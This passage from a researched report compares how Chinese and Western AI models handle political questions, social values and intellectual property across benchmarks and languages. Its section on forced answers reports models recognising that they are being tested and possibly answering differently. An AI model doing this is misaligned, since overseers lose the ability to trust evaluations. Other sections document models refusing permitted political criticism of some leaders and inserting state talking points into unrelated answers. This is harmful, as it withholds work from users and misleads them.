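Speech laws can also affect models whose makers are not subject to them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports a test by Meta's Oversight Board, which asked ten mostly American models to write political criticism of various leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China and Thailand, and 14% of those about freer countries, although the testers were in Australia. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump. In one refusal, it wrote that criticism of Xi could be "sensitive or illegal"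 in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid this behaviour.

### English text and borrowed answers

Cowen, by contrast, expects Chinese models to absorb Western habits of thought. One possible reason is that a Chinese company that wants its model to be good at software, science or international business needs a lot of English text, because much of the material exists only in English. A model that learned to write business memos mainly from American examples may bring American habits to the task, such as checking the terms of service before asking what would benefit the public.

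A model may also process other languages partly through English. Waight and colleagues cite research that found this in Llama models, but Llama learned mostly from English, and a model trained on far more Chinese might behave differently. Study 3 also suggests a limit to English's influence, since new text had the strongest effect on answers in its own language. English text should therefore have the most effect on the answers given to people who write to a Chinese model in English, including many of its foreign users.

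Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, could pass on habits more directly. The new model picks up facts and methods, but it can also pick up which considerations to raise, in what order, and when to hedge or refuse. How much it picks up must depend on the questions. Even thousands of worked algebra solutions would pass on little about politics or property, but answers to requests for advice could pass on a good deal.

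It might not take many examples to change a model's answers, since Study 3 did so with 6,400 documents. But scripted news repeats one line on purpose, while a chatbot's answers on most subjects are mixed, so each chatbot answer would probably have a weaker effect.

The evidence that Chinese models acquired American values through distillation is circumstantial. A committee of the US House of Representatives accused DeepSeek of stealing from American models, according to ChinaFile, and Cowen suspected something similar. Even if both are right, copying would not prove that values were transferred. In a survey by Haslett and colleagues, Chinese models were closer to American than to Chinese respondents, but distillation and shared English training text would explain that result equally well. James Wang, an American technology investor, told ChinaFile that "the data everyone uses is largely the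 same", but few developers publish enough about their data for anyone to check.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train one copy of a model on an American teacher model's answers and another copy on a Chinese teacher model's answers to the same questions. They would then compare the copies on subjects the training did not cover. Study 3 already uses this design, with newspapers in place of teacher models.

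Any Western influence that DeepSeek V4 Pro inherited has limits, since the model repeats official Chinese phrases even in English. This fits Cowen's exception for topics tied to Chinese politics, but it doesn't show how the model handles other topics. Distillation can also run from Chinese models to American ones. Thinking Machines used text from one of Moonshot's Kimi models to train Inkling, so a firm that chose Inkling to avoid Chinese suppliers could still be using a model with some of Kimi's habits.

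## How differently do Chinese and Western models answer political questions?

Chinese models' answers about China's politics favour Beijing more often than Western models' answers do. But the two groups overlap, and the gap is much wider in Chinese than in English. Researchers have studied answers about other countries' politics less, and some of the slant they have found in those answers favours the United States.

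Ozerov published the broadest recent comparison in October 2026 for Vals AI, a company that tests models. It includes at least 25 models, nearly all recent, of which ten are Chinese and eleven are American. Much of the other research covers models that their makers have since replaced.

### The Vals AI scale

Ozerov asked the models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China and let them answer in their own words. Some questions were about facts, some about opinions, and some about what ought to happen. Ozerov asked them in English, Russian, Spanish, Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used in Hong Kong and Taiwan).

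An answer has a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions and narratives, describes the Chinese government in terms a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or sides with government authority on a normative question. Scores run from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and a mixed answer scores zero.

Vals AI's chart appears to list the models from most to least pro-China. DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, comes first, followed by five newer Chinese models, including Kimi K3. A Korean model, Solar Pro 4, is seventh. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro is only fourteenth, behind three American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, comes last.

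Some Chinese models criticise their government without special prompting. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes", adding that the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers had documented the violations extensively. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeat the Communist Party's account of events.

Inkling, the American model trained partly on Kimi's text, ranks nineteenth, next to Claude Opus 5.5. Training on a Chinese model's text evidently doesn't always pass on that model's politics, perhaps because the text was about subjects other than politics.

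Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) describes a benchmark by the German company Aleph Alpha in which a Western model, Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, also gave the Party line, in 17% of its answers. Aleph Alpha blames training examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models, about 3,500 out of 9.3 million. If that is right, a tiny share of the data can matter, but Jarvis AI rightly treats this explanation as the company's interpretation, not a proven cause.

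### Refusing and endorsing

In some tests, researchers found that Chinese models censor political topics by refusing to answer. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026) compares models' answers to 145 political questions. Chinese models refused far more often than others, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The differences shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology does not fully explain them. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the Chinese models in the PNAS Nexus study refused 30% to 60% of the questions, while the Western ones refused at most 3%.

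Ozerov found, however, that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refuse political questions and often endorse the official position instead. DeepSeek's latest model still refuses many. Aleph Alpha also found that DeepSeek differs from the rest. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of 967 questions about subjects that are sensitive in China. The same model refused only 22.5% of the questions in *Model Audit*, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked.

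In Aleph Alpha's test, the six Chinese models each gave balanced answers between 17% and 41% of the time, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small, a French model. The two Western models therefore also differed widely, by 22 percentage points. Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that want to avoid foreign suppliers, so it benefits if Chinese models look bad.

Endorsement is a more serious problem for the user than refusal, because a refusal at least shows that something is missing. When Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the answer began with a fairly balanced description of American practice and ended by defending China's way of governing the internet as good for social stability. A reader in a hurry might accept the whole answer.

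### The language of the question

Most of the models that Ozerov tested, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. This agrees with what Waight and colleagues found. The differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models. Answers were also slightly more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional Chinese.

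An older comparison found a starker contrast. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, put 1,200 questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. They based the questions on Taiwanese news stories but removed names, places and dates, so a report on layoffs at one factory might become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. GPT-4o then judged whether each of the 7,200 answers contained Chinese state propaganda. R1's answers contained the most propaganda in Simplified Chinese, less in Traditional Chinese and almost none in English. Propaganda also appeared in answers about culture and everyday life.

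Newer models have since replaced both of these, and the near-zero result for English may no longer hold, since DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes uses official phrases in English too. The method was also sensitive. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five features, such as slogans and the handling of dissent, and a 1 on any of them was enough for the label "propaganda". In a pilot test, its labels were right about 80% of the time. The researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, which gives them a stake in the subject.

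*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on one subject, Taiwan's sovereignty, and found that the same model could give substantively different answers in Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament.

Two other studies find that language matters less. In the PNAS Nexus study, all models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports on more than 100 prompts to Chinese chatbots on around 30 topics, and concludes that changing the language did not help users get past the censorship. These results are compatible with Ozerov's if language affects what a model says more than whether it answers. For example, a chatbot could avoid a question about a food-poisoning scandal in every language and still praise the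 government more warmly in Chinese.

The tests also omit the languages that matter most for the spread of Chinese models. Vals AI, for example, did not test in Arabic, although Chinese chatbots have become considerably more popular in Yemen. The slant may extend to more languages than those tested. A study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found traces of official Chinese controls in eight languages, including Hindi, Thai and Indonesian, according to an overview by Sarah Cook for CEPA, a policy research organisation.

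### Stated location and agent work

One explanation for the language effect is that a model uses the language to infer who is asking and what answer that person expects. Ozerov tested this by instructing models that they were working inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia, Taiwan or an unstated location. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was Chinese than when it was American. Placing the company in the United States generally reduced the pro-China lean.

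The slant therefore depends partly on the setting described in the model's instructions. A Chicago firm that runs Kimi K3 and includes its name and address in the instructions may see less slant than a test without those instructions would suggest. The study doesn't show what a school in Lahore or a ministry in Nairobi would see, because Ozerov did not test any locations in South Asia, Africa or Latin America.

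Using a Chinese model as an agent also seems to reduce its lean. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using software called a harness to open files and run programs. When Ozerov placed Chinese models in two coding harnesses, refusals, endorsements of official positions and the overall lean typically fell. A coding harness adds its own long instructions, and if these are mostly in English, they may have the same effect as asking the question in English. They may also make the model treat the question as a task to complete. Nobody has separated these explanations, but the result matters because so much of the traffic to Chinese models comes from coding tools.

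### Problems with the score

The definition of a pro-China lean combines things that should be separate. Under the first condition, a model could apparently score as pro-China for accurately stating an official narrative that is true, such as that hundreds of millions of Chinese citizens have escaped extreme poverty. The second condition measures praise from a Western liberal-democratic standpoint. The third counts support for government authority as a lean towards China, although many voters in democracies also want a stronger state.

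A model scores zero if its answers are mixed or cancel out, so a zero does not mean the model is unbiased. On human rights in China, for example, a mixed answer may be less accurate than a critical one. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they do not show how far any model is from the truth.

Refusals are another difficulty. Vals AI's chart lets readers count a refusal as zero, as +1 or not at all. This choice hardly affects the score of a model that nearly always answers, but it could greatly change the score of DeepSeek's latest model.

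Results also changed, sometimes substantially, when Ozerov made the models answer yes or no. Many surveys of AI values use formats like this because the answers are easy to count, and some software requires them. Ozerov tested "decision models", which developers use to sort or approve things automatically, and found that they gave high probabilities to some pro-China positions. Products of this kind don't produce a written answer in which a reader could notice the slant.

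With forced answers, the models also reasoned much more often about what response the test expected. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. A model may answer differently when it treats a prompt as a likely test than when it treats it as a student's request for essay help, and the direction of the difference is unclear. Ozerov's free-response questions are less prone to this problem than multiple-choice ones, but they still look like test questions.

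### Measuring American slant as well

A scale that measures pro-China lean cannot detect pro-American lean. A model that repeated White House press releases would only score as unfriendly to China. Huang and colleagues' study has a similar limitation, because they looked for anti-American sentiment but not for flattery of the United States.

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) is the fairest comparison so far. Lim and Röttger took 30 issues about China from American news outlets and 30 about the United States from Chinese ones, and combined them with 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to a boss, a plot for a novel or an outline for a report. They worded each issue in three ways and used two languages, which produced 36,000 prompts for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled every response as favourable to the issue, neutral, unfavourable or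 a refusal. They chose it because its labels agreed best with human annotators' labels, and it did about equally well in both languages.

Between 43% and 67% of the texts were neutral. The table below gives the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of unfavourable ones, calculated from Lim and Röttger's results.

| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
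|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | +11.6 | +19.0 | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | +3.1 | +8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | +23.2 |
| Qwen3 (China) | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | +28.2 |

In English, all four models wrote more critical texts than favourable ones about the Chinese issues, and the margin was only 4 to 14 points smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. The two groups differed at least as clearly on the American issues, where the Chinese models leaned 9 to 17 points further towards criticism. So someone who wrote in English and switched from GPT-4o-mini to DeepSeek-V3 might have noticed more criticism of the United States before noticing less criticism of China.

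When writing in Chinese, three of the four models, including GPT-4o-mini, produced more favourable texts than critical ones about the Chinese issues. Overall, Lim and Röttger found that language mattered somewhat more than a model's country of origin. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution, was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between countries of origin. Language had the greater effect on many of the Chinese issues, while country of origin had the greater effect on most of the American ones.

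The category names are a little misleading. The American list includes panda diplomacy and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea, and a text in favour of either is not really praise for the United States. Both lists also reflect what one country's press chooses to write about the other, so whether a score is positive or negative matters less than how the models differ. All four models are old, and no one appears to have repeated the study on current ones, but its design covers both countries in the same way and uses tasks that people actually give to models.

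Models also show an American slant when asked to choose between two countries' views of a historical event. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave four models neutral descriptions of 109 events and asked whether one view was correct, both were, or both were wrong. On disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 81% of the time and the Chinese view 19%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 also chose the American view more often than the Chinese one, 31% to 21%, but its most common answer was that both were equally correct. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose the American view 71% of the time.

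The preference was not very stable. When the researchers labelled the two views with the wrong countries, GPT-4o-mini's choice of the American label fell to 26%, and it often rejected both views. When they told it to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese view 95% of the time. The dataset has only 14 disputes between the two countries, which the team ran three times each, and these models have also been replaced. Still, the results fit Cowen's suspicion that a Chinese model can start from American assumptions, at least about the past.

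### Politics outside China

CEIAS, a Slovak research institute that studies Asia, ran the largest test of whether Chinese models bring up China when asked about other countries. In April 2026 it asked four of them the same 40 questions about 36 countries, on topics from food and geography to elections and protests. It also asked the same questions about Taiwan but analysed those answers separately. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much unnecessary material about China it contained.

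Some answers turned to China when the question was about something else. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Of the 5,760 answers in English, 551 scored 2 or 3, meaning that material about China had replaced much or all of the requested content.

The topic triggered these failures, whichever country the question named. Kimi failed in 69% of its answers about the treatment of political opposition, and DeepSeek V3.2 failed in 19%. Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 failed much less often, except on territorial questions. All four models answered normally about food, education, history and most economic subjects.

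On the ten worst topics, the rate of serious insertion rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. GLM-5's rate rose from 8% to 62%, while Qwen 3.5's stayed at about 14%, so not every Chinese model showed the language effect.

Cowen made an exception for issues tied directly to Chinese politics. The CEIAS results suggest that the exception should also cover rights and dissent anywhere, since Kenya's opposition parties have nothing to do with Beijing. The results do not suggest that it should cover every topic. Aleph Alpha likewise found that Chinese models gave mostly balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China.

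CEIAS tested no Western models, so it has no figure for how often an American model inserts American positions in the same way. It also accessed the models through OpenRouter, where hosting companies may add their own instructions, so the downloaded weights might behave differently.

CEIAS took the idea from *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, a chapter in the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2026 report. The service asked DeepSeek about Russia's attack on Ukraine and found that about 80% of the answer consisted of Chinese official talking points, although the question had not mentioned China. DeepSeek's answer about the killings of civilians in Bucha described the international investigations and added that China had always supported peace. It gave no answer when asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes there. Its answers about older events, such as Estonia's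 return to independence in 1991, were more neutral.

The service does not say which version of DeepSeek it used, how many questions it asked or how it chose the examples it printed. The transcripts show a slant in the answers, but they cannot establish the service's conclusion that Beijing aims to instil a distorted world view in the West.

In a more systematic test, the non-profit project Policy Genome asked six chatbots, in English, Ukrainian and Russian, seven questions about Russian disinformation. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, January 2026) reports that DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but 29% of its answers in Russian used Kremlin terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion. The four Western chatbots answered correctly 86% to 95% of the time and never endorsed propaganda outright, but in 5% to 19% of cases they treated an established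 fact as a matter of perspective.

These percentages come from very few answers. With seven questions, 29% is two answers, and the Western models' range for false balance is consistent with one to four answers out of 21. *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* (Samokhodskyi), the project's methods page, disclaims any attempt to prove intent or infer causes. DeepSeek's slant appeared only in Russian, so its two bad answers could well have come from Russian web text rather than any decision in China.

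Western models also treat governments unequally. In the Meta Oversight Board's test, according to Osmonbekov, the American model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested protest flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused every one against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and the king of Thailand. A user making all these requests would get more criticism of democracies than of autocracies.

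Models from different countries can also share a frame. In a small, informal comparison in July 2026, Russia Matters asked chatbots from five countries nine questions about the war in Ukraine. All but one of the chatbots said the war began in 2022, including Russia's Alice. That date is a frame because many people count from 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, which makes the events of 2022 an escalation rather than a sudden invasion.

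A model's advice may also contradict the slogans it repeats. *Hawkish AI?*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, tested models on decisions about crises, alliances and military intervention. DeepSeek-V3 tended to recommend steps that would escalate a conflict. Yet when the Estonians asked about a real war, DeepSeek repeated China's calls for restraint and dialogue. A diplomat who asked it for both a summary and a recommendation might therefore have received China's official position and advice that contradicted it. However, the two tests may have used different versions of DeepSeek, and the one CSIS examined has since been replaced.

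### Official terms in routine work

Ozerov also gave models tasks that only touched on politics. In some of these tasks, models including OpenAI's newest image model inserted official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China. Avoiding Chinese suppliers therefore does not fully avoid the problem.

Taiwan seems to be a special case for Chinese models. When CEIAS asked about the island's national cuisine, Qwen 3.5 said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China and then called its food an important component of Chinese cuisine. Across all 40 topics, 81% of the four models' answers about Taiwan contained significant official messaging, far more than for any group of questions about ordinary subjects elsewhere.

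A map label or an entry in a list of countries is easier to miss than a lecture on sovereignty in a reply about noodles. Ozerov warns that such terms can enter a user's work if nobody reviews the output. A company that took no position on Taiwan may then pass them on, under its own name, to people who never used the model.

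## What do models say about social progress and intellectual property?

Chinese models mostly give the same socially liberal answers as American ones on gender, family and sexuality. No published study appears to have compared their answers about intellectual property, so the evidence is limited to a few related measurements and public arguments.

### Piper's test in six languages

In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Piper (2025) put 15 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Piper took some questions word for word from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of beliefs in many countries, and wrote others as requests for advice. Human translators turned the English questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Each model answered every question three times in each language, for 810 answers in all, so that Piper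 could see how much the answers varied by chance.

Most answers changed little with the language or the model. When a woman asked whether it was her fault that her husband had hit her during an argument, all the models answered in every language that it was not, and they consistently suggested a hotline or support group. ChatGPT gave much the same advice in every language to a parent who did not "believe in" a son's being gay, which was to listen without judging and to read more. The models strongly disagreed that a son's education matters more than a daughter's. They sometimes declined to say whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else, but when they answered, they typically strongly agreed, whereas only 12% of the people in the real survey strongly agreed.

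Most of the differences that Piper did find were hard to interpret. The models refused borderline questions more often in English and French than in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put tolerance first in English and good manners first in Chinese. Chinese culture doesn't easily explain this difference, because DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first when answering in Chinese.

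Protest was the clear exception. Piper's imaginary user wanted to join a demonstration against new labour laws, but the user's sister thought it was dangerous. In English, DeepSeek helped the user reassure her. In Chinese, it also did this but reliably tried to talk the user out of going, for example by suggesting a lawful petition instead. ChatGPT gave advice on protesting even in Chinese.

The test was small, and Piper judged which differences mattered by reading the answers. DeepSeek was the only Chinese model, so its caution about protest could be one company's choice. Some questions also cannot distinguish Western values from Chinese ones. For example, China has had a law against domestic violence since 2016, so a model trained entirely on official Chinese text might also have suggested a hotline. Claude, at least, reasoned in English before answering in other languages, which may explain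 some of the uniformity.

A larger study supports the exception. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared DeepSeek's ratings of how acceptable conduct was in various scenarios with those of four Western models. DeepSeek's ratings differed most from the others when the scenario was in Mandarin and concerned institutional matters such as corruption. The effect was modest. In a randomly chosen pair of one DeepSeek rating and one Western rating, one side would be higher about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. CEIAS likewise found that Chinese models behaved oddly when asked about opposition and protest, even in another country.

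### Where surveys place the models

Researchers often summarise a country's values on the Inglehart–Welzel map, based on answers to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. One axis runs from concern with survival to self-expression, which includes trust in strangers, signing petitions and acceptance of homosexuality. The other runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's models on the map and found them near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

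*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) extended this to twelve models in August. It seems to be the newest study of this kind to include Chinese models. Two models refused too many of the ten questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including Yi-6B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, all fell in the self-expressive half. GPT-4o was 0.5 map units from Yi-6B and 2.4 from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

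Those distances don't reliably show which model is more liberal than another, though the study is good evidence that models lie on the liberal side of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question with different random seeds and with 30 versions of the instructions, some friendly and some combative. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the resulting variation was larger than the spread between models. A change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units, as far as GPT-4o is from Claude. The Chinese models were also small and old, with at most 7 billion parameters.

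Haslett and colleagues used bigger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, and compared them directly with Chinese and American people. They used 19 survey questions about whether an act, such as divorce, can be justified, and a 36-item questionnaire about moral priorities. On the 19 questions, the models' answers were on average 0.30 more similar to an American's than to a Chinese person's, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. That gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese also made little difference.

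A few items account for much of the gap. Models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and improperly claiming government benefits. Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the gap came from items about caring for others, which the models and Americans rated highly. Haslett and colleagues suggest that models score high on care because developers everywhere train them to be harmless. But the questionnaire separates the two countries poorly, since the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people.

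People rarely use chatbots to answer questionnaires, so writing tasks give better evidence here. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined real requests for essays, blog posts, songs and other writing with 212 political issues that users had raised, and gave the resulting prompts to eight models, three of them versions of Qwen2.5. The models took almost the same positions. Averaged over all the issues, the two least similar models differed by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two issues with by far the largest differences were both about Chinese politics, and the Qwen models accounted for most of the disagreement. On 20 issues with data on American voters, every model was much closer to Democrats than to Republicans, and all of them wrote overwhelmingly in favour of same-sex marriage. These models date from 2024, but no other study tests so many issues in such ordinary tasks.

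### Harmony and autonomy

Some researchers do find that Chinese models express different values from Western ones. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models' answers prioritise autonomy while Chinese models' answers favour harmony. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scales, which rate cultures on traits such as acceptance of hierarchy. Qwen matched China on all of the scales, but DeepSeek resembled the United States on several, including acceptance of hierarchy.

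*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), which used a survey based on the same scales, also found DeepSeek's answers close to American ones, even in Chinese and when the model was told to answer as a Chinese person. GPT-4o, an American model, adapted its answers to either country when the language or instructions changed. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that all eleven models, five of them Chinese, favoured individual autonomy over tradition, though the researchers tested this only in English.

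Part of the disagreement comes from the prompts. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tested ten models in eleven languages and found more variation than Piper did. The answers changed with the language of the prompt and with any mention of a culture. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* put 101 survey questions to four newer models, including Qwen3-235B. Naming a country often shifted the answers substantially, but not always towards what people in that country believe.

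The studies also measure different things. Whether homosexuality is acceptable is a moral judgment, and the models agree on judgments like this. Harmony and autonomy are priorities, which matter most when two good things conflict. A model could consider homosexuality fully acceptable and still advise a gay son not to embarrass his grandparents at New Year. Differences in priorities would be easy to miss in a survey, and they are closer to what this report calls a frame.

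### Replacing a model or replacing a neighbour

If the models agree on social questions, a user who switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek will get much the same advice about a daughter's schooling. The advice will change more when someone asks a model instead of an aunt, a teacher or an imam. For example, a father in Cairo who asks about his gay son will probably get advice from either chatbot that few of his neighbours would give.

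The evidence on these subjects therefore fits Cowen's account better than Ng's. The Diplomat's *The 3 AI Problem* (2025) likewise describes DeepSeek as often socially liberal on topics with no official narrative. The choice of model still matters for questions about protest.

Some researchers treat the models' liberal tilt as a bias that developers should correct, while Piper thinks the models are right about equal education and likes the idea of people everywhere sharing one reality. This disagreement is about values and doesn't affect how large the change would be. A model's answer changes nothing unless the father accepts it.

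### Intellectual property

The World Values Survey asks whether stealing property can be justified, but not whether copying can. Researchers who study models have not tested their views on copying either. Tests such as *IPBench* (2025) measure what models know about the law. DeepSeek-V3 did best on its Chinese questions, with 78.7% correct, and GPT-4o did best on its English ones, with 73.2%. A model might rely on whichever legal system it knows best, but its knowledge of what a patent covers doesn't show whether it thinks patents do good.

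Guey and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing views on intellectual property. They asked models to agree or disagree with statements about seven subjects of rivalry between China and the United States, and scored the answers from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-American). The average gap between American and Chinese models was 1.50 on Taiwan, 0.84 on technology and semiconductors, and 0.38 on trade. On technology, the Chinese models were almost neutral, at +0.03, while the American models favored their own country, at +0.87. American models may also be the more partisan ones in disputes about copying, but that is a guess, because intellectual property was not among the seven subjects.

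Another possibility is that all models lean the same way because they are AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to recommend AI when asked where to invest or what to study. Changing a job title to an AI-related one raised the salary they predicted by about 10%, with every other detail the same. Such a model might side with AI developers against novelists wherever it was made, but Trabelsi and colleagues did not test this.

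### Theft, equal taking and the common good

Without measurements, the way people argue is the best guide to how models might differ. People have framed the public dispute about DeepSeek in at least three ways.

American critics accuse DeepSeek of theft because, in their view, OpenAI spent heavily to make a model that answers well, and a rival that trains on those answers benefits without paying. The legal basis for this accusation is weaker than the word "theft" suggests. Dresser, in *Legal Perspectives Training AI Models Like ChatGPT and DeepSeek*, argues that OpenAI has no intellectual property rights in ChatGPT's outputs, so DeepSeek cannot have violated them. A breach of OpenAI's terms of service would be a separate contract complaint.

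DeepSeek's defenders reply that OpenAI did the same thing first. *The AI that Silicon Valley fears*, an early 2025 opinion column in the South China Morning Post, calls the accusation hypocritical because OpenAI trained on vast amounts of web text without regard for its owners' rights. *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft?*, from the American law firm Winston & Strawn, points out that OpenAI defended itself against The New York Times by claiming fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and that this makes it awkward to call DeepSeek's similar conduct theft.

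The courts have partly accepted the fair-use argument. According to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), one ruling allowed Anthropic to train on books but not on pirated copies, and another favoured Meta. The US Copyright Office rejects the popular comparison between training a model and a person learning by reading, because a model copies with a precision, speed and scale no reader can match. Even if OpenAI is a hypocrite, that does not settle whether copying is acceptable, because one could conclude that both companies may copy or that neither may.

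The third frame starts with the public. The same newspaper column says that all innovation builds on other people's work, and praises DeepSeek for giving its model away. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* summarises a fuller version of this argument from the editors of the *Beijing Cultural Review*, a magazine influential among Chinese liberal intellectuals. They write that DeepSeek has forced large technology companies to reconsider "maintaining dominance through intellectual property and capital advantages", and they credit socialism with making more humane AI possible. Jeffrey Ding, who runs ChinAI, finds some of the comparisons too crude. The editors also leave open who will pay to develop new models if anyone may copy existing ones.

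Any difference between American and Chinese models would probably be one of emphasis, because the frames of theft and the common good don't divide neatly into American and Chinese. OpenAI complains of copying in one dispute and defends it in another, the White House promotes open models, and Dresser thinks both OpenAI and DeepSeek acted lawfully.

Copyright rules can also affect which worldviews enter a model. Ko argues that Taiwan's strict copyright law keeps Taiwanese writing out of training data, which leaves a larger share for text from mainland China. Someone who wants AI to represent Taiwanese perspectives might therefore want weaker copyright there, or a collective licence that pays the authors.

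### The memo under each frame

The following example is invented, and no model wrote it. Suppose the software firm from the first section wants to train a customer-service model on 50,000 answers from a competitor's closed model. The competitor's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build rival products. The competitor trained its own model on web text without asking the authors. Every memo below is consistent with these facts.

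| Frame | Opening question | Facts near the top | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Whose work is this? | The competitor's costs, the ban in its terms, the risk of a lawsuit | Don't do it. Buy a licence or pay staff to write examples. |
| Equal taking | Does the competitor follow the rule it wants to impose? | Its own use of web text, its fair-use arguments in court | Go ahead, keep a record of the legal reasoning, and don't complain if others copy the firm's outputs. |
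| Common good | Who gains if this technology spreads? | Prices, the competitor's market share, customers who now go without | Go ahead if the firm will publish the resulting weights. Otherwise start from an open model whose licence allows it. |

A manager who checked each memo for errors might find none, but the memos would still give different advice, both on this case and on the next. If a start-up later copied the firm's own chatbot, a manager who had absorbed the first memo would call a lawyer, while one who had absorbed the second would feel obliged to let it go.

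### How to measure the difference

A proper test could reuse most of its methods from the studies above. Researchers would test perhaps 20 current models, half of them Chinese, with at least two from each company. Guey and colleagues tested only one model from every company except OpenAI, which made it hard to separate a country's influence from a company's. The models would write memos, emails and lesson plans for 50 workplace cases about copyright, patents, training data and distillation. As in *IssueBench*, the requests would resemble those of real users, and none would ask for the model's opinion.

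Each case would have three versions: a Chinese firm copies an American firm's model, an American firm copies a Chinese firm's model, and one firm copies another with no nationalities given. Comparing the answers would distinguish a bias toward China, where a model excuses copying only when China benefits, from a general view about property, where it excuses copying by anyone. Guey and colleagues similarly gave the models each statement in both its original and reversed forms, so that a model that simply agrees with everything scores near zero.

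With three languages and ten wordings of each request, the test would produce 90,000 texts, far fewer than *IssueBench* did. Portuguese would be a sensible third language, since Guey and colleagues found that it shifted answers about China only a seventh as much as Mandarin did. Software would have to score most of the texts, but readers from several countries should first score a sample without knowing which model wrote each text. They would record the recommendation, the first reason for it, and the frame that takes up the most space. Following Nguyen and Ahmad, the researchers would then check whether the gap between countries is larger than the variation from rewording the same request.

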